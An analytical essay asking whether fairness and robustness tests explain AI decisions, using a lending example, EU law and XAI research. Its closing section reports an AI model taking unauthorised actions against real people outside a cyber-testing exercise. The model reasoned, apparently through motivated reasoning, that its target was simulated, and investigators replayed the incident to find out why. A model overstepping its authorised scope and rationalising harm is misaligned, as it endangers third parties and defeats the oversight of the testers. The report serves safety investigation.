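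Suppose the lender adopts this principle and refers every applicant whose score is less than 5 points from 30 to a member of staff. Ben, who is 4 points short, gets a letter saying that his application is too close to the line for an automatic decision. Ana is 7 points short and gets an automatic refusal. If postcodes are held fixed, the lender's rule amounts to a local robustness test with a minimum ε of 2.5, which Ana passes at 3.5 and Ben fails at 2. Ben's letter also explains why he didn't get an automatic decision.

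The match is this close only because the lender's score measures an applicant's distance from the decision boundary. A neural network's confidence doesn't always reflect that distance. A network may be very confident in its answer about a picture and just as confident in a different answer after a tiny change to the picture. It then passes a confidence threshold both times but fails a robustness test. A fragile model can also meet the knowledge limits requirement without becoming robust, by declining to answer wherever it is fragile.

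### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender might be both, or it might have bought its model from a software company.

As adopted in 2024, Article 13 does make test results part of its transparency requirements. Providers must give deployers instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. A company selling the lending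 model might therefore have to disclose how the model's error rates differ between groups.

But Article 13 doesn't treat these figures as explanations. It has separate entries for a system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and for information that helps deployers interpret the output. Those entries would be largely redundant if robustness levels and group performance already explained the output. The information also goes to the lender rather than to Ana.

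Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, cope with errors and faults, and resist attacks such as adversarial examples. A provider could meet these requirements with a model whose decisions nobody can explain, although Article 13 would still apply.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, points out that the deployer must provide the explanation, even when a human makes the decision with the help of an AI system's output.

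The Act doesn't define "explanation", so courts will have to work out what Article 86 requires. The main elements of the decision about Ana would presumably include her income, debt and postcode. Neither a robustness level for the whole model nor an approval ratio is an element of that decision in any ordinary sense.

Fairness testing has its own legal basis elsewhere in the Act, partly because it often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. Providers of high-risk systems could already process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets deployers do so too, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

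The same amendment postponed Articles 13 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that fall under the EU's product-safety laws, such as those in medical devices.

The amendment doesn't change Article 86, which is outside the chapter that contains the postponed rules. Article 113 of the EU AI Act sets a general application date of 2 August 2026, so on the face of it the right to an explanation already exists. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether Ana could use Article 86 yet.

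### The Court of Justice on changing the data

Ana would have a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied for years. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The main ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

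A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that she had very good credit, despite the refusal.

An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive at least the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

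The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it did not endorse the expert's list. Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used. The explanation's main purpose is to let them express their view and contest the decision.

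The Court set a standard for the explanation in this case without defining explanation in general. The words "actually applied" make that standard stricter than the ISO/IEC draft, which accepts a justification that may have had nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't satisfy the Court with a plausible reason for refusing CK if its system had used a different one.

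The Court then made a suggestion that bears directly on robustness tests. It said that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court permitted this kind of explanation but did not require it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

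On the most natural reading, the Court had something like a counterfactual explanation in mind. The lender could tell Ana that she would have got the loan with 7 more income, regardless of how it computed that figure. But the Court's wording could also cover a robustness result. If the lender tells Ana that no shift of less than 3.5 in her income and her debt would have changed the outcome, it informs her of the extent to which a variation in her data matters. This is less useful to her because she doesn't learn which change would have got her the loan.

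Either statement would be incomplete on its own, because Ana must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used. "7 more income" leaves out her debt and postcode, and the robustness result leaves out her postcode. Once the lender tells her it used her postcode, she can ask what would have happened in postcode A, and the answer gives her the best grounds for a challenge.

Fairness tests have no comparable place in the judgment. The list of other people's scores would have let CK compare herself with them, much as the ICO's fairness explanation does, but the expert wanted it to check the agency's information. The Court held that if a company believes the information contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must submit the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An approval ratio for 200 applicants needn't reveal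 anything about any one of them, so this rule may not prevent the lender from sending it to Ana. But the ratio doesn't describe how the lender used her income, debt or postcode, and if she received only the ratio, the lender would still owe her an explanation.

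## The argument that explanations and test results are the same kind of measurement

An approval ratio alone wouldn't satisfy the Court of Justice, but mathematically it has a lot in common with the explanations that XAI methods produce. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that SHAP, LIME and similar methods are statistics of the same kind as fairness and robustness measures. They also argue that these measures usually have a clear meaning, while the most popular explanation methods don't.

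### Statistics of a function

A statistic, in the ordinary sense, reduces something complicated to something simple. The mean, for example, reduces a whole distribution of incomes to one number. Bordt and colleagues apply the same idea to models. They define a statistic of a function as any rule of the form

F: 𝓕(ℝᵈ) × 𝒫(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ

Here 𝓕(ℝᵈ) is the set of all functions that turn d numbers into one number, 𝒫(ℝᵈ) is the set of probability distributions over those d numbers, and the last ℝᵈ stands for a single input. F takes a model, a distribution of inputs and a single input, and returns a list of k numbers. It doesn't have to use the distribution or the single input.

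The paper's ten examples begin with generalization error (how badly a model does on new data) and fairness measures. The list also includes SHAP, LIME, the derivative of the model, the closest input with a different label, and two methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. Robustness metrics aren't listed by name, but the paper says the definition covers them too.

Four such statistics for the lender look like this:

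| Statistic | What it needs besides the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap between the groups | the 200 applicants | 0.18 |
| Robustness threshold, postcode fixed | Ana | 3.5 |
| SHAP attribution | Ana and the reference applicant | (−5, −2, −10) |
| Closest input with a different label | Ana | (45, 12, A) |

The last result depends on how one measures distance. Bordt and colleagues add up the changes to the inputs. If the lender codes postcode A as 0 and B as 1, moving Ana to postcode A counts as a change of 1, while getting approved in postcode B would take a combined change of 7 in her income and debt. So the closest approved applicant is Ana herself in postcode A. If the lender recorded money in hundreds of thousands instead of thousands, the 7 would become 0.07, and the closest approved applicant would live in postcode B.

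The argument itself is short:

1. Explanation methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search are statistics of functions.
2. Fairness and robustness measures are statistics of functions.
3. So explanation methods do not differ from fairness and robustness measures in mathematical kind.

Both premises hold with small corrections. The approval gap depends on each applicant's group, and the error rate depends on the right answers. Neither the group nor the right answer is an input to the lender's model, so the distribution has to cover more than the d inputs. Some methods for neural networks also examine the network's internal parameters, and for these Bordt and colleagues would replace the function with the parameters.

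Even if explanations and fairness measures are the same kind of measurement, it doesn't follow that fairness measures are explanations, and Bordt and colleagues don't infer this. They write that, to have explanatory value, a statistic must formalise an intuitive concept as well as reduce a model to a few numbers.

### Which statistics have an interpretation

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an *interpretation* if it formalises an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two arguments that come close. One is convergence, where several independent attempts to formalise an idea turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computable functions in the 1930s. The other is derivation, where someone lists the properties that any formalisation should have and proves that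 only one candidate has them all.

According to Bordt and colleagues, robustness, fairness and accuracy measures all pass this test, and so do two types of explanation, counterfactuals and anchors. If a model has a small robustness threshold, a subtle change to the input can change its output. Counterfactuals show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Anchors are rules that pick out a region where the model gives the same output all or most of the time. An anchor for Ana could be that the lender refuses everyone in postcode B who earns at most 45 and owes at least 6.

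Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important to a prediction, but the many attribution methods often give very different answers. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all be formalising the same concept, a situation they call divergence. Practitioners have no standard method either. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, the 24 who mentioned feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

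Even one method can give different attributions for the same prediction when the reference applicant changes. If the reference applicant earned 90 and lived in postcode B, SHAP would attribute −45 to Ana's income and nothing to her postcode, instead of −5 and −10.

Disagreement among the dominant explanation methods is weak evidence that they have a less clear meaning than robustness and fairness tests, which most surveys exclude from explainable AI (XAI). Fairness measures disagree with each other too. The same decisions can satisfy equalized odds but fail statistical parity, so the two criteria can't both be correct definitions of "fair". Robustness thresholds also change with the distance measure used.

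Fairness measures and SHAP can both be defended as answering narrower questions. A fairness measure can show whether both groups get loans at the same rate, and SHAP shows exactly how much Ana's score changes, averaged over all orders, when her values replace the reference applicant's one by one. The difference is that people outside the field ask about approval rates, while hardly anyone asks about averages over orderings. That still favours the fairness measures, but it means that how much interpretation a result needs is a matter of degree and depends partly on who is asking. It also depends on the model. The lender's score is a plain sum, so SHAP's −10 is the 10 points that the formula takes off for postcode B.

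Rudin (2018) had already argued, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that many methods that claim to produce explanations actually compute "summary statistics of predictions", and that researchers should call them that. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a simpler model that imitates its predictions might produce the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule could match the predictions well even though the original model never uses race. If an explanation has to be faithful to the model's own calculation, as Rudin thinks, then neither this rule nor an approval ratio is an explanation.

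### Why explanations can't replace the measures

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations aren't meant to determine whether a model is fair. Researchers already have statistics that formalise fairness, so an auditor should use those instead of inferring fairness from a general-purpose explanation. The same applies to robustness. This is sensible advice, particularly since attributions can hide unfairness.

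It applies even to models that anyone can read. Bordt and colleagues discuss generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each input, as the lender's score does. Someone who inspects such a model can see how changing an input would change a prediction, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once it is in use. If the lender published its formula, Ana could check every weight, but nobody could calculate the 60 and 42 approvals without knowing who applies.

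The approval figures are just as poor a substitute for the formula, since Ana couldn't learn from them that she was 7 short. Bordt and colleagues still give explanations a role in fairness work, which is to help developers find out why a model is unfair.

This is why they would ask which specific questions a statistic can answer, rather than whether it is an "explanation". They doubt that any single statistic could formalise something as broad as trust or understanding. On this approach, the approval ratio answers a question about two groups, the threshold of 3.5 answers a question about small changes to Ana's finances, and there is no further fact about whether either one is an explanation.

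That is probably the better question for researchers who design new methods. But a court still has to decide which questions an explanation must answer. Many people would consider "why?" the most important, whereas Bordt and colleagues deliberately take a broader view.

### What the definition lets in

"Statistic of a function" would be far too broad as a definition of explanation, because a rule that returns the number 7 for every model would qualify. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, gives two better examples. One rule ignores the model and returns the largest number in the input, which for Ana is her income of 45. The other returns the model's output, which is perfectly faithful to the model but useless as an explanation, because it tells Ana only that the lender refused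 her.

Bordt and colleagues accept this. They say that a method is a statistic of a function whether or not it is useful or has an interpretation, and that anyone who claims more for it must show that separately. The definition does exclude reweighing, which Linardatos and colleagues classified under interpretability, because reweighing changes the training data and doesn't measure the model. It also excludes the contact details for a human review that the ICO counts as part of an explanation.

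Günther and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, that the recipient must learn something from the explanation about how the model behaves on other inputs. She starts with all the models she considers possible and keeps only those that give the output she received. She then keeps only those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this second step can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

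Popular methods often fail this test unless the recipient already knows that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no splits) of any depth, but informative if the depth has a limit. Suppose Ana knows her score from the lender's model, her attribution of (−5, −2, −10) and the reference applicant's details. If she also knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can recover the entire formula, because 5 less income lowered her score by 5 points, 2 more debt lowered it by 2, and postcode B lowered it by 10. If the model could be anything, she learns nothing about how it scores anyone else, because the attribution depends only on the scores of eight hypothetical applicants who mix her values with the reference applicant's.

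Counterfactuals have a similar problem. If a search program finds an approved application near Ana's, she learns only the output for that application. If the program guarantees that it has found the *nearest* one, she also learns that the lender would refuse every application closer to hers. That guarantee is informative even for very complicated models, and it is itself a local robustness result. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about robustness or complexity to explanations to make them informative. Some explanations may therefore need robustness measures, even though they can't replace them.

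Approval rates seem to explain less than local robustness guarantees do. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor that holds only some of the time is uninformative for deep trees, because a tree can produce any finite set of decisions and still match the anchor's percentage. Much the same reasoning would apply to a group's approval rate in a large population. The rate has a clear meaning, but for a complicated model it wouldn't let anyone work out a single decision, whereas a local robustness guarantee lets them work out the decision for everyone in the region it covers. This is a reason to ask separately whether robustness tests and fairness tests explain anything.

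### What the shared form is good for

Statistics with the same form can be useful for very different things. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. In one example, a doctor uses a model trained on hospital data to help decide whether to order a biopsy. The paper compares four explanations: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same predicted label, and the most similar patient with a different predicted label. The two similar patients provided more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations provided much less than the patient's own data.

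All four fit the definition of a statistic of a function, so we can't use the definition to predict which of them will help. The comparison is about the disease rather than the model, so it doesn't show which method gives the best understanding of the model. By the same standard, the 18-point gap helps an auditor a lot in deciding whether to investigate the lender, but it gives Ana almost no help in deciding how much debt to pay off.

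The shared form gives researchers a reason to borrow standards of evidence from statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people and, using standard analyses, found apparent signs of social emotion. The paper reports that explanation methods can likewise produce plausible results for neural networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. It proposes treating explanations as estimates with stated uncertainty and testing them against alternative hypotheses.

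Fairness testers can already do this. Suppose the lender's 200 applicants are random samples from two large groups. If the model approved both groups at the same rate overall, a gap of 18 points or more would turn up only about 1% of the time. This figure, known as a p-value, is easy to misread as a 1% chance that the model approves both groups equally. Bordt and colleagues use the misreading of p-values to argue that if people misread statistics that have an interpretation, they will certainly misread those that don't.

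### The link to sensitivity analysis

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that interpretable machine learning (IML) is a form of sensitivity analysis, which has a long history in engineering and environmental science. Their general formula takes a model, a dataset and the settings of the explanation method, such as how wide a neighbourhood LIME samples, and returns an explanation. It is close to the formula Bordt and colleagues use. Scholbeck and colleagues write that "every IML method simply computes sensitivities", although they don't claim to cover every conceivable interpretation.

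Scholbeck and colleagues also think sensitivity analysts are clearer about their aims. An analyst first decides whether to look for the most important inputs or for those that can safely stay fixed, then chooses a suitable measure. In machine learning, the method often determines what "important" means. This criticism is very similar to the complaint about missing interpretations.

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, extend the link to fairness. They show that common fairness criteria correspond to sensitivity indices, with the protected attribute in the role of the input. Statistical parity corresponds to the share of the output's variance that group membership accounts for:

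Var(E[f(X) | S]) / Var(f(X))

where S is the applicant's group. The lender approves 51% of all applicants, and each group's rate is 9 points away from that. The numerator is therefore 0.09² = 0.0081, the denominator is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499, and the index is about 0.03. With equal approval rates it would be zero. This is the same type of index that, applied to the lender's scores, came to 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and postcode.

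Bénesse and colleagues also use an index that leaves out any influence a protected attribute has through other inputs. For the lender this second index is zero, because income, debt and postcode fully determine the decision. Group membership therefore matters only through those three inputs. Bénesse and colleagues call this indirect influence a "bouncing effect". The two indices give more information about how the gap arises than the approval ratio does, though they don't show which of the three inputs is responsible.

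Because the model in this example is a weighted sum, anyone who knows the sensitivities and the shortfall can also calculate the robustness threshold. This calculation doesn't work for more complicated models, because their sensitivities can change from one input to the next.

### Should explanations resemble human ones?

Bordt and colleagues name one main alternative to their position: that an AI system's explanations should resemble those people give of their own behaviour. On this view, Ana should be able to learn why the model refused her much as she could by asking a loan officer. They say that papers rarely state this view outright, but that it has greatly influenced the field and encourages hopes of general understanding and trust that simple methods can't fulfil. They think the similarity between human and algorithmic explanations is superficial and that most explanation methods are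 technical tools for experts.

Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation is valuable only if the people who deal with the model can understand it and act on it. They also warn that a generative model's explanations may sound coherent without reflecting how the model behaves, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by how human they sound.

The case against the human model of explanation is weaker than the rest of the paper. Bordt and colleagues say they focus on what the field has done rather than on what it could be, and the failures of existing methods don't show that their aim was wrong. The two views also agree about some explanations. "You would have got the loan with 7 more income" is a statistic of a function, but a loan officer might also say it, and Bordt and colleagues accept that people can understand counterfactuals without special training. But if Ana asked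 why the lender refused her and the officer said it approves 42 out of 100 people in her group, she would probably ask again.

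## The objection that a test shows what a model does but not why

Ana wants to know why the lender refused her, and an approval rate only describes what its model does. The main argument against counting tests as explanations generalises from cases like hers:

1. An explanation answers a why-question.
2. A test result reports only that a model behaves in a certain way.
3. So a test result is not an explanation.

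Linardatos and colleagues classify disparate impact testing under interpretability, but they come close to accepting this objection when they concede that such testing gives no insight into the causes of bias.

The argument works only if a report of what happens never answers a why-question, and that is false. "A ball hit it" only reports an event, but it can explain why a window broke. A fact can't explain itself, however. The lender's 18-point gap doesn't explain why the gap exists, though it might explain why a regulator opened an inquiry. In explainable AI, the facts that need explaining are a model's outputs and the patterns in them. Whether a test result can explain one of those depends on what a why-question asks for and on what the tester did to get the result.

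### What a why-question asks for

The idea that explanations answer why-questions is widely shared. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, start their review of theories of explanation from it, and Miller adopts it as a definition. But Miller allows explanations to answer other questions too, and ranks the questions by the reasoning they require. Answering "What happened?" requires only associations between events. Answering "How did it happen?", which for Miller includes what-if questions, requires simulating a change and checking whether the event still occurs. "Why did it happen?" is the hardest to answer, because it requires imagining a past event undone and working out what would have followed.

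That last step is easy with a model, though it is hard in history or medicine, where nobody can rerun the past. The lender can resubmit Ana's application with only the postcode changed. Because the formula always gives the same output for the same input, the result is exactly the decision she would have received. The same rerun therefore answers the what-if question and supplies the counterfactual needed to answer Miller's why-question.

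The contrast that Miller finds in why-questions can also be between two times, according to the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. Ana might ask why the lender refuses her now when it approved her last year. If her income and debt are the same as last year but she has since moved out of postcode A, the move fully answers her question, even if nobody knows how the model weighs income. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton for the point that answering a contrastive question requires knowing only what differs between the two cases.

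Miller would still reject the approval rate as an answer to Ana. According to Miller, people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations of an event unless they are also told what causes the generalisation.

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation fits reruns of a model especially well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward's interventionist account holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. A causal explanation combines a generalisation, E = f(C), with the actual value of C. Together they must imply what happened and show how E would have differed if C had been different, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different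 questions".

For Ana, the generalisation could be that applicants in postcode B who owe 12 get a loan if and only if they earn at least 52. She earns 45, so it implies that the lender refuses her and that earning 7 more would have reversed the decision. This generalisation holds for any income but fails if her debt or postcode changes. On Woodward's account, a generalisation with such limits can still explain. Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, fails when the spring breaks, but it explains what the spring does before then. The lender's whole formula is a better explanation because it covers more changes.

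The account also excludes irrelevant facts. In a standard example, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, because the outcome would have been the same without them. Similarly, citing Ana's phone number in a refusal letter wouldn't explain the refusal, because the model ignores the number.

Many philosophers of science want an explanation to show how a cause produces its effect. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. For "mechanists" such as Carl Craver, an explanation must describe the parts of a system and how they work together to produce the outcome. Craver finds even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse deficient, because it identified a role for channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but didn't specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close them. Schuster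 and Boge quote the mechanists' demand that an explanatory model "must in addition reveal the causal structure of the mechanism". Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail often does an explanation no harm and can improve it.

If mechanists are right, the objection succeeds, because running a model on chosen inputs never reveals its parts. But the same objection applies to LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, which also work from a model's outputs. Few people in the field would accept excluding all of these methods, since that would leave explainable AI with little more than readable models and research into the internal workings of neural networks. Someone who wants to keep counterfactual explanations but exclude every robustness and fairness test needs a different reason.

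### Observing a model and changing its inputs

Some tests do show only how a model behaves. When the lender counts 60 approvals in one group and 42 in the other, it observes the model's decisions on the applications it happened to receive. The count doesn't show which feature of those applications made the difference.

Other tests change one input and hold the rest fixed. To see what this adds, suppose that the lender's 200 applicants are split evenly between postcodes A and B, and that the model approves 66 in A and 36 in B. The difference of 30 percentage points could come from the postcode deduction, from lower incomes or larger debts in postcode B, or from some combination of these, and we can't tell which from the two approval rates alone.

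The lender takes the 100 applications from postcode B, changes only the postcode on each to A, and runs the model again. If it now approves 48, the deduction accounts for 12 of the 30 points, and differences in income and debt account for the other 18. The lender has learned part of the reason for the gap without examining the model's internals, by a procedure that meets Woodward's definition of an intervention. It doesn't need to randomise, because it compares each application with an altered copy of itself, so hidden differences between applicants can't affect the result.

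The equivalent test for one person is to resubmit Ana's application with postcode A, which the model approves. The statement "The lender refused you, and it would have approved you in postcode A" describes two pieces of behaviour, and on Woodward's account it is also a partial causal explanation of the refusal. Some algorithms build explanations from a series of robustness tests.

Such a test explains the model's output, but it may not predict what happens when someone acts on the result. If Ana moves to postcode A and borrows 4 to pay for it, her debt rises to 16, her score is 45 − 16 = 29, and the lender refuses her again. Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality as a separate goal for this reason. A model has it if the change it predicts would also occur in the real system. Ana's counterfactual correctly explains the refusal, even though it is bad advice about moving.

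Changing an input can also leave the output the same. If Ana's application gets the same refusal with a different phone number, the lender learns that the number had nothing to do with it. This rules out one possible explanation, which is often how an investigation makes progress, even though it doesn't explain the refusal.

### The formula and the lookup table

Tests that change inputs still have a limit, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose incomes are whole thousands from 0 to 200, debts are whole thousands from 0 to 100, and there are two postcodes. That makes 201 × 101 × 2 = 40,602 possible applications. One lender calculates each score with the formula. A rival's program looks up the score and the decision in a table with one row for each possible application. The two lenders agree on every application.

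No test that works by submitting applications can tell the lenders' programs apart, because their approval rates, robustness thresholds, counterfactuals and SHAP attributions are all identical. Bordt and colleagues build this into their definition of a statistic of a function, since they use "algorithm" to mean the function a program computes, regardless of how the program computes it. An auditor who wants to know which lender uses the table has to look inside the programs.

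For a mechanist, then, the two programs' refusals of Ana have different explanations. One program subtracted her debt and 10 more points from her income and got 23. The other found a row marked "refuse" without subtracting anything.

Yet much of what Ana wants to know is the same for both lenders. Either would have approved her if her income had been 7 higher or if she had lived in postcode A. If it is wrong to hold her postcode against her, it is equally wrong when the lender uses a table. On Woodward's account, these facts explain both refusals equally well, because each lender's output depends on the inputs in the same way.

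The mechanism still matters on Woodward's account, because people can also intervene on the parts of a program. Changing the 10 in the formula to 5 raises the score of everyone in postcode B, while editing a row of the table changes the result for one combination of income, debt and postcode. Nobody could predict this difference from the lenders' past decisions. The philosopher Michael Strevens suggests how explanations of behaviour and mechanism fit together. Scientists often treat part of a system as a black box and take what it does as given. The resulting explanation is acceptable, but describing what is in the box would deepen it. "You needed 7 more income" is an explanation of this sort.

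With the table, unlike the formula, we can also ask why the scores follow a pattern. The table contains 20,301 pairs of rows that differ only in postcode, and in every pair the score for postcode B is exactly 10 lower. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Presumably someone used the formula to fill in the table. If so, the formula explains the table's contents, although the program doesn't use it when it runs. Where a model's behaviour came from is a separate question from how its output depends on its input, and a test of the finished model rarely shows where the behaviour came from.

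The thought experiment also favors testers by assuming that they know the output for every input. Suppose one row of the table contains a mistake and refuses a rich applicant with no debt. An auditor who checks 1,000 rows at random has a 97.5% chance of missing it, while an auditor who reads the formula can see that it has no such exception. Checking every input is infeasible for most real models. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. Knowing the mechanism is valuable partly because it covers inputs that nobody has tested.

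### Testing instead of explaining

Some authors accept that tests and explanations are different and conclude that tests are often the better choice. They argue that if a model demonstrably works, people may not need to know why.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think an explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it. Their examples include sorting mail by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft. They think explanation becomes necessary when people's formalisation of the problem has an "incompleteness", so that no test captures everything they care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify when they estimate a missile's position, for example. By contrast, a clinical system that optimises cholesterol levels might ignore whether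 patients will stick to the treatment, and measuring cholesterol more precisely won't reveal the omission.

Fairness in lending is another of their examples, since people's idea of a fair lender may be too abstract to write down in full. Suppose a lender lowers the score it requires from one group until it approves both groups at the same rate. It passes a test of statistical parity, but it still deducts 10 points from applicants who live in postcode B. Someone who sees the deduction may object to it for a reason that no one had written a test for.

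This is a good reason to look beyond a fixed list of criteria, but a weaker reason to think that only explanations can fill the gap. Even a published formula doesn't show whom it disadvantages, and a tester who varied each input in turn, with no fairness criterion in mind, would also find the 10-point deduction. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations just one of the ways to make such gaps visible.

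The philosopher Maya Krishnan is more sceptical, and *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem". Krishnan argues that words like "interpretability" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. This makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability, such as justifying a model's outputs and preventing discrimination. Krishnan thinks there are often other ways to solve these problems. The lender, for instance, can measure its approval gap and change its model until the gap closes, even if no one can interpret the model.

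That argument is persuasive for goals that don't involve understanding, but some goals do. CK, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, needed an explanation to contest her refusal. She couldn't have contested it without knowing how the agency had used her data, however many tests the model had passed. Krishnan's complaint about vagueness also weakens the objection to tests, because if "explanation" has no precise meaning here, neither does the claim that a test result is not an explanation.

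The case for testing is strongest in medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that today's methods can't reliably explain individual decisions to doctors or patients. A heat map may show that a model relied on a certain part of an X-ray, but a doctor still has to guess what about that part mattered. Ghassemi et al. would rather rely on thorough validation across diverse groups of patients, and reserve explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors looking for faults. They compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors trust because of clinical trials although nobody fully understands how it works. London (2019) had argued similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where medicine's knowledge of causes is incomplete, verified accuracy can matter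 more than the ability to explain a result.

The comparison with drugs is apt, but it shows that validation and explanation overlap. A randomised trial is Woodward's paradigm example of an intervention. If patients do better in hospitals randomly assigned to use a diagnostic model, the trial explains the improvement by their doctors' use of the model. It doesn't explain the model's own behaviour, such as why it flagged one patient and not another.

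Schuster and Boge raise the more practical difficulty that nobody knows how to judge when the evidence from testing is sufficient and diverse enough. They mention adversarial examples and "Clever Hans" predictions, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. A model could likewise score well on X-rays from one hospital by recognising a mark that its scanner leaves on images of the sickest patients, and then fail at a hospital with a different scanner. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats this kind of failure to generalise as one of two reasons why opacity is a problem in medicine. The other is that opacity can get in the way of good joint decisions by doctors and machines. Validation at more hospitals, which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend, would help with generalisation, but it would do less for a doctor who disagrees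 with the model about a particular patient. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, that figure doesn't show whether this patient is among the other 5%.

### Replaying an incident with different facts

A recent investigation shows that behavioural tests can partly answer why a model acted as it did, even when nobody has a full account of the mechanism. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but it also took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of the 43 test runs. In the most serious case, the model targeted a maintainer of a software project, whom it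 described in its written reasoning as a simulated part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The figure of 9 in 43, like the lender's approval rates, is an observation that doesn't establish the cause. One obvious explanation was that the model had too little information to determine that its target was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with different facts. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and added up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then continued the run with a simulator responding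 to the model's actions, so that nothing reached the outside world.

The edits did not change what Mythos 5 did. It continued in all 25 runs with 16 edits, just as it did with none. This rules out missing information as the explanation, at least in the replays. When the researchers asked the model directly about its situation, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise.

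A mistaken belief is harder to rule out than missing information. As the replays went on, the model became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, without having found any evidence for this. It might have started with the right information and then reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", partly because all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which counts against a general lack of ability as the cause.

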